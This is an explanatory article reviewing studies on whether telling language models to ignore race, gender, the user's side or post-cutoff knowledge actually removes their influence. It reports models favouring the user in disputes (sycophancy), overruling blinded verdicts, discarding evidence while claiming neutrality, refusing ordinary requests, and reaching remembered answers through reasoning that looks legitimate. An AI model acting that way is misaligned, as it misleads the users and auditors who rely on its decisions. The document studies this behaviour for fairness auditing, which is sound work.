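| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé, yes or no | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Résumé and company details, yes or no | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Résumé and company details, reasoning first | 2.4 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Résumé, company details and "top 10%" rule, reasoning first | 7.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |

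The company details produced gaps of 7 to 9 points in all three models, despite the instructions. Among the open models, Mistral Small 24B had the largest average gap, nearly 12 points. The gaps reached 15 points for some individual instructions. Women also had an advantage over men in most cases, though it was usually smaller.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that asking for reasoning eliminated the gap until the "top 10%" rule brought it back. Their figures support this well for Gemini. But GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by almost 4 points when it reasoned first, and the rule added less than 1 point. The Claude results are harder to compare because the first two rows come from Claude 4 Sonnet and the last two from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet had rejected almost everybody under the rule.

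A gap in percentage points can also look small when a model accepts few people. With the "top 10%" rule and the third instruction, GPT-4o chose 6.3% of white candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates for interviews. The gap is only 6.3 points, but Black candidates were twice as likely to be chosen.

The first row of the table could have the opposite problem. The models accepted most candidates when they saw only a résumé, which left less room for a gap. Converting the overall acceptance rates to log-odds makes the comparison fairer. Without company details, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 83.7% of white and 84.8% of Black candidates, a difference of about 0.09 in log-odds. With company details, it accepted 63.2% and 72.1%, a difference of about 0.41. If the log-odds difference had stayed at 0.09, the gap with company details would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 9. So the company details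 increased the influence of race, and the lower acceptance rate explains only a small part of the wider gap.

No instruction worked best for every model. With company details, the short legal reminder left GPT-4o with a gap of 1.3 points, the smallest for any of the three commercial models, but it left Claude 4 Sonnet with 11.3, one of the largest. The wording from Tamkin and colleagues left Mistral with a gap of 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the other three instructions, but it left Gemini with 10.8. A company that tested an instruction on one model could not assume it would work on another.

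Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés mentioned Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, and others Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The four open models still favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, by 2 to 8 points on average. The fourth instruction warned against assumptions based on "affiliations", but Gemma-3 12B's gap under it was 10 points, larger than under the other three. The colleges may also differ in prestige or in other ways that affect a model's decisions, so race may not explain all of this gap.

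Every prompt in these experiments contained an ignore instruction, so Karvonen and Marks did not measure the gap without one. Their results show that a feature can still influence decisions after such an instruction, but not how much the instruction changed that influence. A gap of 9 points could remain after an instruction that reduced it from 20, increased it from 5, or had no effect.

### A test with and without the instruction

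Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues do make this comparison in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (June 2026). They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the most recent), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

Female names raised the scores by 0.16 points on average. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to completely ignore the candidate's name and gender, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. This instruction is more specific than "use no bias" because it identifies the feature and where the model can find it.

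They report no meaningful reduction in the gap. The results for individual models are a little less uniform. The table shows the average difference between female and male names divided by the standard deviation of the differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.46) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.32) |
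| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.21) |

The estimates fell by about a quarter for GPT-4o and Gemini and by about half for DeepSeek, but rose for Llama. The intervals overlap, so the instruction may have helped some models slightly. It clearly did not remove gender's influence on GPT-4o or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured women without the instruction, by 0.34 on the same scale. Removing the name, in contrast, eliminated nearly all the gap.

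### Why the results disagree

Realism is the explanation that Karvonen and Marks emphasize, and their own results support it. But more realistic prompts do not always produce larger gaps. In June 2025, Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models to set interest rates for Black and white loan applicants. One version of the prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score. A more detailed version added income, age, the size of the loan and other facts that lenders normally use. The table shows how many basis points more the models charged Black applicants on average:

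| Model | Race and credit score only | Detailed application |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |

The extra information reduced the gap in two models, increased it in two and reversed it in Command R. It also made four of the five models less likely to give the two applicants different rates at all, and barely changed that likelihood in the fifth, Llama 3.1 70B. The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. Facts about the applicant give the model a better basis for its decision than race, which would fit the smaller effects that Adamczyk and colleagues found for students with concrete school records. A description of the company's culture doesn't describe the applicant's merits, but it may change which qualities the model selects for.

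Karvonen and Marks tested whether phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds had encouraged the models to favour minorities. When they deleted these phrases, gaps of a similar size remained. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also led to advantages for Black and female candidates. Something other than the explicit mentions of diversity must therefore have contributed, but the experiments do not identify it.

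Cook and Kazinnik warn that instructions to ignore race may mask bias without removing it, but they did not test one. They did test telling Mistral the race of the loan officer it was playing. When the prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants if told it was a white loan officer, 37 less if told it was a Black one, and 1 more if told it was a Latino one. An instruction to ignore race might therefore also shrink the gap for reasons unrelated to ignoring race. The loan officer's race had much less effect with the detailed application, where the three gaps were 14, 7 and 9 basis points.

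The form of the answer also affects whether an instruction appears to work. Bowen and colleagues show this most clearly because they measured both approvals and interest rates with the same model, loans and instruction. The gap in approvals disappeared, but more than a third of the gap in interest rates remained. GPT-4 Turbo approved about nine in ten of these loans, so a yes-or-no answer may have been too coarse to show a small remaining disadvantage. An auditor who had asked only for approvals would have concluded that the instruction completely removed the influence of race.

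The direction of the gap is another possible reason. Bowen and colleagues started with a gap against Black applicants. The gaps that remained in Karvonen and Marks's tests favoured Black and female candidates, and those in Hoffstedde and colleagues' tests favoured women. Developers train models not to discriminate, and much of that training may consist of examples that protect minorities and women. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude 2.0 might have generalized too far from such examples and begun to favour these groups. If so, telling a model not to discriminate might make it even less likely to reject a Black candidate, which would close a gap against Black candidates but widen one in their favour.

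The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Tamkin and colleagues' best instructions greatly reduced gaps that mostly favoured minorities and women. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in favour of Black candidates even with two instructions that prohibited favouritism in either direction. They tested no prompts without an instruction, so it is unknown whether the instructions contributed to those gaps. The Japanese test did include prompts without the instruction, and in most of the models the instruction did not increase the advantage for women.

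The gaps also don't always favour the same groups. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Much of this gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But in a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three out of four models when they played an ordinary recruiter. A model can therefore favour women when it scores candidates and men when it estimates their pay, and an instruction that corrects one bias could make the other worse.

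Differences between the models are harder to isolate because most of these studies changed the model, the task and the instruction at once. GPT-4o is a partial exception, since both Karvonen and Marks and Hoffstedde and colleagues tested it on hiring. In the Japanese test, it had the strongest preference for women. In Karvonen and Marks's simplest prompts, where its racial gap was only 1.1 points, it still chose women 3.8 points more often than men. GPT-4o therefore preferred women under several different instructions in two languages, even without any company details.

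Karvonen and Marks also tested Tamkin and colleagues' "Illegal to discriminate" wording, on newer models. When the prompt included only a résumé, the racial gaps with this wording were at most 1.4 points in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, much like the favourable result for Claude 2.0. When the prompt also included company details, the gaps were 7 to 11 points. A bank or employer that wants to rely on an instruction therefore has to test it with the full prompt it will use, and retest it whenever the model or the surrounding text changes.

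## Ignoring a feature compared with never seeing it

When a model treats two groups alike after an ignore instruction, the instruction may still have changed the decisions for both groups. A bank that tells a model to ignore race presumably wants the decision the model would make from a file that doesn't mention race. To test whether instructions produce that decision, Christian and Mazor gave two models each case in three versions, one that stated race and gender, one that also told the model to ignore them, and one that left them out.

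### Smaller gaps, larger distances

Christian and Mazor began with the 70 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and found faults in them. In two scenarios, "yes" harmed the person, for example by suspending their account. Christian and Mazor removed these and three others that were confused or implausible. The language model that filled in the templates had also changed more than the demographic details. It called some 60-year-old military recruits "young" and others "elderly", depending on their race and gender. Of the sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, 91% also differed in other words. Some of the gaps that Tamkin and colleagues measured may come from these differences in wording.

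Christian and Mazor wrote one fixed template for each of the remaining 65 scenarios and changed only the race, the gender and the grammar that depends on them. With two genders and four races, this made 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out both race and gender, and the models' responses to these were the blinded decisions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial one. Both are well behind the models of late 2026. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over 50 requests for each prompt.

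The table shows the average distance from the blinded decision, in log-odds:

| Request | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore all gender and race information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the decisions further from the blinded ones. The last request describes the blinded decision most precisely, but it produced the largest distances, about four times the original distance in Qwen and more than twice in GPT-4.1.

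An auditor who looked only at group gaps would have seen an improvement, because the gaps mostly shrank. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions. Qwen also still favoured women, and slightly more so under "ignore" and "if you didn't know".

In Qwen's results, the gaps between groups shrank while the distances from the blinded model's decisions grew. Stating race and gender made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" overall, and each instruction made a "yes" more likely still. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore the two features. The "if you didn't know" instruction had its largest effect on people whom the blinded model would have turned down. The instructions therefore brought the groups closer together partly by making a "yes" more likely for everyone.

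In some scenarios, an instruction reversed the bias. Without one, GPT-4.1 favoured men for a scholarship by 0.67 in log-odds. When asked what it would have decided if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95. For the same scholarship, Qwen favoured women by 0.22 without an instruction and men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. Christian and Mazor do not report how common such reversals were.

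An increase of 3.85 raises an even chance of "yes" to 98%, but it barely changes the probability for a model that is already almost certain of "yes". Some of the distance may come from the added sentence itself, since Christian and Mazor report no test of the instructions with a blinded prompt. With Qwen, they also supplied the opening words of the answer and changed those words for the "ignore" and "if you didn't know" instructions. With GPT-4.1, only the instruction changed, and the distances also rose.

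### A redacted version in the same conversation

The models may have failed because they had to imagine the redacted text, so Christian and Mazor gave them one. They showed each model the full scenario, asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender, and inserted a correct redacted version as if the model had written it. They then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to answer from the redacted text alone.

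Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect on either model's answers. But the distance from the blinded decision was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, well above the distances with no instruction. GPT-4.1's answers had become too positive and Qwen's too negative.

### Disputes in which the user takes a side

The same problem arises when the feature is the user's own position. Models often side with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates who disagree about cleaning. Every prompt contained both people's full accounts. Prompts for the same dispute differed only in which account the user called "my side" and which came first, so the facts could not explain a difference in the verdict.

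For each dispute, the researchers measured the log-odds that the model would side with one party when that party was the user, then subtracted the log-odds when the same party was the opponent. The average difference was 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. In an evenly balanced dispute, a difference of 16.1 could mean that a person has a 99.97% chance of winning as the user and a 0.03% chance as the opponent. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so in most, but leaned against the user in a minority.

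Instructions barely helped Qwen, whose average difference stayed above 11 under all of them. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, left differences between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the opponent, with a difference of −5.9. A user who asks for impartiality this way could lose a dispute that the blinded model would have decided in their favour.

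### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool that starts a new conversation, in which the feature need never appear. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the full case and the ignore instruction.
2. It writes a new prompt that leaves out the feature.
3. The tool sends this prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which has no access to the original conversation.
4. The copy answers, and the first model reads the answer.
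5. The first model gives the final decision, which may differ from the copy's.

The models often didn't use the tool. With the "ignore" instruction, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. With the "if you didn't know" instruction, Qwen called it in 8% and GPT-4.1 in 35%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it.

The models' redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but under the "ignore" instruction it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls. Qwen left them in 78% of its calls and sometimes also named the race or gender. Some calls described the case but omitted the question, which the fresh copy could not get any other way.

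To find out what the models would do with a properly blinded answer, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves. They calculated the final probability of "yes" from both answers the copy might give:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after the copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after the copy's no)

Suppose the copy answers "yes" 70% of the time. If the first model keeps 98% of the copy's "yes" answers and changes 5% of its "no" answers to "yes", its own rate of "yes" answers is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 70%. If it changes 30% of the "no" answers instead, its rate rises to about 78%, and some of the feature's influence may have returned.

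In the decisions about race and gender, both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. Their decisions were closer to the blinded decision than when they had no instruction, and no demographic group had a significant advantage. This was the only one of Christian and Mazor's methods that reduced both the gaps between groups and the distance from the blinded decision.

Consulting a fresh copy worked less well in the disputes, where the copy saw the parties as, for example, "Person D" and "Person Q". Both models usually accepted the copy's verdict, which made them much less sycophantic. However, they overruled it more often when it sided against the user, and a significant bias towards the user remained. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The pattern shows that the user's identity still affected the decision after the model had read a blinded answer,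 but not that the model recognized this as favouritism. It may have treated the copy's verdict as one more opinion to weigh.

Anyone who can reliably redact the prompt could use the copy's answer as the final decision instead of having the first model decide. The tool's advantages are that the model can do the redacting and that an auditor can read both the redacted prompt and the copy's answer. Using the tool requires at least one extra request.

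Christian and Mazor expect stronger models to still need such a tool, because a more capable model also has a more complex self to simulate. This argument applies best when a model is asked to predict what it would have decided if it hadn't seen the person's gender. The instruction to "ignore gender" only requires a model to reach its own answer without using gender, not to predict a copy's answer, and more capable models might become better at following it.

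### When the model discards the evidence too

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They also gave the ignore instruction when there was nothing to ignore, a check missing from the work above. Their experiment is a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other the same proportion of blue ones. The model sees a chip from one urn and has to estimate which urn it came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The model doesn't know this figure and cannot check the report. Before using the report, the model rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1.

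The game has a mathematically correct answer. If a share *p* of the chips in the red urn are red and the participant's reliability is *r*, a report of "red" should raise the log-odds of the red urn by

ln(((1 − *p*) + *r*(2*p* − 1)) / (*p* − *r*(2*p* − 1)))

With 70% red chips and a reliability of 0.8, this is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. With a reliability of 0.5, it is exactly 0, so the report has no effect. Arnold and colleagues treat a stated reliability of exactly 0.5 as the model declining to assess the participant. The models rarely gave values just above 0.5, which suggests that declining was a separate choice and not just strong distrust.

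Only the description of the participant varied. It could be "another participant", someone left-handed, "a Black participant" or a white male professor, among others. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,600 sessions. The largest racial difference appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller OpenAI model, at high effort:

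| | Described as Black | Described as white |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to assess | 46% | 9% |
| Average reliability when assessed | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Average reliability over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The model trusted Black participants slightly more when it assessed them. An audit that dropped the sessions with no assessment would find this small advantage for Black participants and miss the much larger loss. In one session about a Black professor, the model wrote that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession". It then assigned a reliability of 0.5, which discarded the professor's report along with the description.

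Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 never declined and trusted Black participants slightly more. GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger OpenAI model, declined white participants more often at low effort, 47% against 35%. The 46% and 9% figures are therefore an extreme case, but they show that a model can respond to a sensitive feature by discarding relevant evidence.

Telling Luna to ignore the description made it decline more participants. At low effort and without this instruction, it declined 34% of Black and 13% of white participants. When the researchers told it to treat the description "as irrelevant to their reliability" and assess the person like any other participant, it declined between 63% and 93% of every group, including participants with no description. The instruction therefore changed decisions even when there was no feature to ignore. Warning the model that reports are not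 always accurate also raised the rates, to 72% for Black and 37% for white participants.

Feedback worked better. In a longer version of the game, the same participant made twelve reports, and the program scored the model's stated reliability after each one:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. For a participant who is truthful 80% of the time, always stating 0.5 scores 0.75 per round, while stating 0.8 scores 0.84 on average. An accurate estimate therefore scores higher, but the model needs evidence to form one. When Luna was told that it was being scored but never told whether the reports were true, it declined almost everybody in the first round and its estimates stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds.

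When the program revealed the true colour after every round, Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. The difference between its estimates for Black and white participants with identical records was never distinguishable from zero. Luna's estimates followed a standard formula, (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2), which gives 0.75 after eight true reports out of ten. In four of the five model configurations that played this version, the racial gap fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

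Feedback of this kind gives the model something better than the description to rely on. It doesn't show that the model would ignore the description without a record, and several models declined nearly everyone in the first round. Such feedback also requires outcomes that are known soon. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

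### Replacing the feature with a random one

Another method hides the true value of a feature and puts a random one in its place. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, call it out-of-context prompting. To decide from a biography whether someone is a nurse or a surgeon, for example, the model goes through these steps:

1. It rewrites the biography to hide every direct or indirect reference to gender.
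2. The program picks "male" or "female" at random.
3. The model rewrites the text again so that it fits the chosen gender.
4. The model predicts the occupation from the new text.
5. The program repeats the process, usually three times, and takes the majority answer.

If the rewriting works perfectly, the gender in the final text has no connection with the person's real gender. Men and women with otherwise similar biographies then have the same chance of each answer. This equalizes the chances without guaranteeing the blinded decision. Let *b* again be the blinded decision, *m* the effect of mentioning gender and *v* the difference between the two values. A text that is male half the time and female half the time has average log-odds of

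½(*b* + *m* + *v*/2) + ½(*b* + *m* − *v*/2) = *b* + *m*

The difference between the groups disappears, but the effect of mentioning gender remains. Chance can also affect a single case, since one person's three texts might all be male and another's all female.

Cotta and Maddison aim for what they call stratified invariance, which means that among cases sharing some relevant property, such as the person's real occupation, the distribution of answers does not depend on the feature. They measured the largest difference in the rate of one answer between two values of the feature within any such group. They tested nine combinations of task and feature on each of three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B), for a total of 27 comparisons.

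Out-of-context prompting reduced the bias in 23 comparisons. Tamkin and colleagues' "Ignore demographics" instruction reduced it in only 9 of the 24 comparisons in which the researchers tried it. For example, when GPT-3.5 Turbo classified online comments by toxicity, the difference between comments mentioning Muslims and those mentioning Christians was 34 percentage points. The instruction lowered it to 30, and out-of-context prompting lowered it to 6. Each estimate rests on only 200 texts, so small differences in single comparisons mean little, but the overall pattern clearly favours out-of-context prompting.

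On average, the method changed the models' accuracy score by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was 0.10, for GPT-4 Turbo on toxic comments. Repeating the method three times takes nine requests instead of one, because each repetition includes two rewrites and a prediction. The method's most demanding assumption is that the model can write what the text would have said if the person had belonged to another group. Cotta and Maddison acknowledge that training data rarely contains both versions of the same case, so a model has few examples to learn from.

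### What redaction leaves behind

Fresh copies and random replacement both depend on finding the feature in the text, which is easy when only a name reveals it. Hoffstedde and colleagues used an automatic filter to replace Japanese candidates' names with a neutral marker, and it missed none. The male and female versions of each résumé became identical, so no systematic gap could remain. Removing the names did not otherwise shift the scores. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the marker, so the researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of this analysis.

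Longer documents are harder to redact. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports without explicit mentions of race, people's names or skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, examined a program they had built that uses GPT-4.1 to redact these reports. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 reports from across the United States, it left at least one legally prohibited detail in 3.3% of them. An earlier version, measured against a stricter list that included locations, had failed on 30%. Its misses included abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

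Even a perfect redaction under the state's rules would leave clues. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a statistical model could tell cases with white suspects from other cases in the same county. Their measure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen non-white suspect as more likely to be non-white than a randomly chosen white one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Information available | Chance of correct ranking |
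|---|---|
| Full report | 0.82 |
| After the redactions required by law | 0.70 |
| After also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour | 0.63 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.53 |

The additional redactions removed 43% of the signal that remained beyond the basic facts. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of redaction overlap slightly, but the result suggests that addresses and neighbourhoods, which the law allows prosecutors to see, are important proxies.

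Résumés contain proxies too. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, left out the names, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, and they inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies. Across 18 models, Chinese and white men did best, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. Differences in skills cannot fully explain these results, although a robotics club might suggest a useful skill as well as a gender. In a separate test that changed only the stated language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models, although no job required Chinese.

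Chen and Xiao (2026) then tested in *Beyond the Name* whether deleting the languages would be enough. In 620 Australian résumés, they gave every applicant the same language and varied only the description of community work and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

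However, this hardly affected the applicants' scores. Any shared difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and Xiao found an apparently severe bias when they forced models to choose between two résumés, but it disappeared when they allowed ties. Most of the models also shortlisted everyone, so shortlisting could show little difference between the groups. Together, the two studies show that a model may infer a redacted feature and use it, as in Singapore, or infer it with no measurable effect.

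Some proxies are part of how people write. In Keita and colleagues' test of salary estimates, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gender gap where their effect was detectable. The gendered descriptions accounted for the rest, so deleting the résumé's header would leave much of the gap. German grammar also gives clues to gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender remained recoverable from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymization and gender-neutral rewriting.

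### When the feature is relevant

Removing every proxy would often remove information needed for the decision. Walia and colleagues argue that a prosecutor should usually see a victim's words as the victim spoke them, even if the dialect suggests somebody's race. The alleged offence can also correlate with race, but nobody could make a charging decision without it. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), which describes a tool for hiding names from models that analyse data, raises the same problem with disease names. A disease name can lead a model to use what it has learned about the disease, but the name may also be essential to the task. The tool therefore lets users decide which columns of their data to hide.

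The blinded decision was unsuitable even as a benchmark when the feature was age. Christian and Mazor dropped age from their experiment because they couldn't separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of it. One of the original scenarios concerns joining the military, where the law sets age limits, and some versions described a recruit aged 100. A model that didn't know the recruit's age would make a worse decision, so a large difference from that blinded decision would be a good sign.

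The blinded decision can also be poor for reasons unrelated to relevance. Walia and colleagues point out that if most suspects in a county belong to one group, a prosecutor who cannot see race may assume that every suspect belongs to it and treat them all more harshly. A model might make a similar assumption. In Kusner and colleagues' insurance example, the insurer needs to know a driver's race to correct for the preference for red cars. Christian and Mazor also accept that a decision is sometimes fairer when the decision-maker knows the feature.

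In such cases, neither telling the model to ignore age nor just deleting the age is the right approach. An employer that may enforce a minimum age of 18 but must not prefer younger adults could check the minimum separately, then send the model a file without the age. If the permitted and prohibited uses can't be separated this way, the employer has to specify which uses of age are allowed and test the decisions against that rule.

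## Telling a model to ignore facts it knows or figures it has seen

Removing information from a prompt, as a bank might remove an applicant's gender from a file, does not remove what the model learned in training. Suppose an analyst in 2026 asks a model to forecast American economic growth for 2015, using only what people knew in 2014. The prompt contains nothing from 2015, but the growth figure may be encoded in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output. Redacting the prompt therefore cannot produce a blinded decision, which would require a copy of the model trained without any text written after 2014.

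Researchers have tried ignore instructions anyway because testing a model on real forecasts means waiting months or years for the outcomes, while predictions of past events can be scored at once. Such tests are valid only if the model can disregard everything after a pretended cutoff date. That date is earlier than the model's real knowledge cutoff, which is when its training text ends.

### Recall under a pretended cutoff

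In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) first measured how much GPT-4o had memorized. For dates before its real cutoff in October 2023, its figures for American unemployment were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points, and its figures for economic growth by 0.15. For later dates, the average errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They put this instruction in the user's message, in the system message (a separate text in which a developer sets general rules) or in both. The table shows how often the model was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5%, leaving out refusals:

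| Location of the instruction | Right, 1990–2010 | Right, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 98% | 98% | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 99% | 67% | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 98% | 69% | 38 of 51 |

The instruction failed when it appeared only in the system message. The model's growth figures for 2011 to 2023 were off by only 0.05 points on average, an accuracy no forecaster in 2010 could have achieved. The instruction had a clear effect when it appeared in the user's message, but mostly by making the model refuse to answer. The 69% in the last row represents only 9 right answers out of 13. A model trained only on text up to 2010 might have guessed instead of refusing.

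Results for the stock market were similar. When told to pretend that its knowledge stopped at the end of 2015, GPT-4o gave daily values for the S&P 500 that were off by an average of 0.05% for dates before the cutoff and 0.03% for dates after it.

### Hiding the company and the date

Another approach is to hide which event the question is about, but the remaining details can act as a proxy for what was hidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements from companies' calls with investors, replaced names, numbers, places and dates with neutral markers, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and it identified 66% of the calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones. From one masked statement about delayed shipments and "design centers", it worked out the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year.

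Companies are harder to identify from shorter texts. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time, barely more than the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. But a headline that doesn't reveal the company may also be too vague to support a forecast.

As with the redacted résumés, recognizing what was hidden doesn't prove that the model used it. When GPT-4o saw a month of masked headlines together, it identified 21% of the companies if the headlines came from before its real cutoff and 29% if they came from after it, when it could not have memorized the outcome.

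### Why a correct forecast proves little

Suppose a model told to pretend its knowledge ends in 2010 forecasts strong growth for 2014, and growth was strong. The model may have reasoned well from older data, or it may have remembered the answer. A wrong forecast is just as ambiguous, because the model may have reasoned from older data and been mistaken, or it may have used its knowledge of the period to give the answer a typical forecaster would have given in 2010.

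Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any answer a model gives under such an instruction is compatible with any decision it might have made without the information. Some evidence is still useful, since recall is the only plausible explanation for fifty growth figures with an average error of 0.05 points. But a good forecaster will often be right about an election or a ceasefire, so a high score on questions like these is not enough to show recall. Researchers need to compare it with the score of a model that could not have known the answer.

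### Pretended and real ignorance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions became known before any of the models' real knowledge cutoffs, and the outcomes of the other 276 became known after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models had to pretend not to know the outcomes of the earlier questions, but they really didn't know the outcomes of the later ones.

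Forecasts received a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitical ones, perhaps because models memorize widely reported events more thoroughly.

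Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference once the instruction was in place, although their written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after the pretended cutoff. The three models trained specifically to reason at length (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) were worse at pretending than the other six, with a remaining gap of 0.086 compared with 0.064. With step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

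Li and colleagues suspect that training which rewards correct answers teaches models to reach a remembered outcome through reasoning that looks legitimate. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models may have memorized more, since the other six models include smaller ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right.

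### Were the later questions harder?

To check whether the later questions were harder for everyone, which could explain the gap, Li and colleagues scored the human forecasters on Metaculus, using only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. The humans scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a gap of 0.011. The average gap for the nine models under the instruction, calculated from the figures above, was about 0.07.

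This check is weaker than it looks because the humans could read current news, while a model that perfectly obeyed the instruction would have used no information from after January 2023. Such a model would have had to predict up to about 16 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones, so it might have done worse on the later questions.

A comparison between two models avoids this problem. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's real cutoff but, by Li and colleagues' dating, before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23. Both models received the same questions and the same pretended cutoff, so DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions probably came from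 information it was supposed to ignore. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

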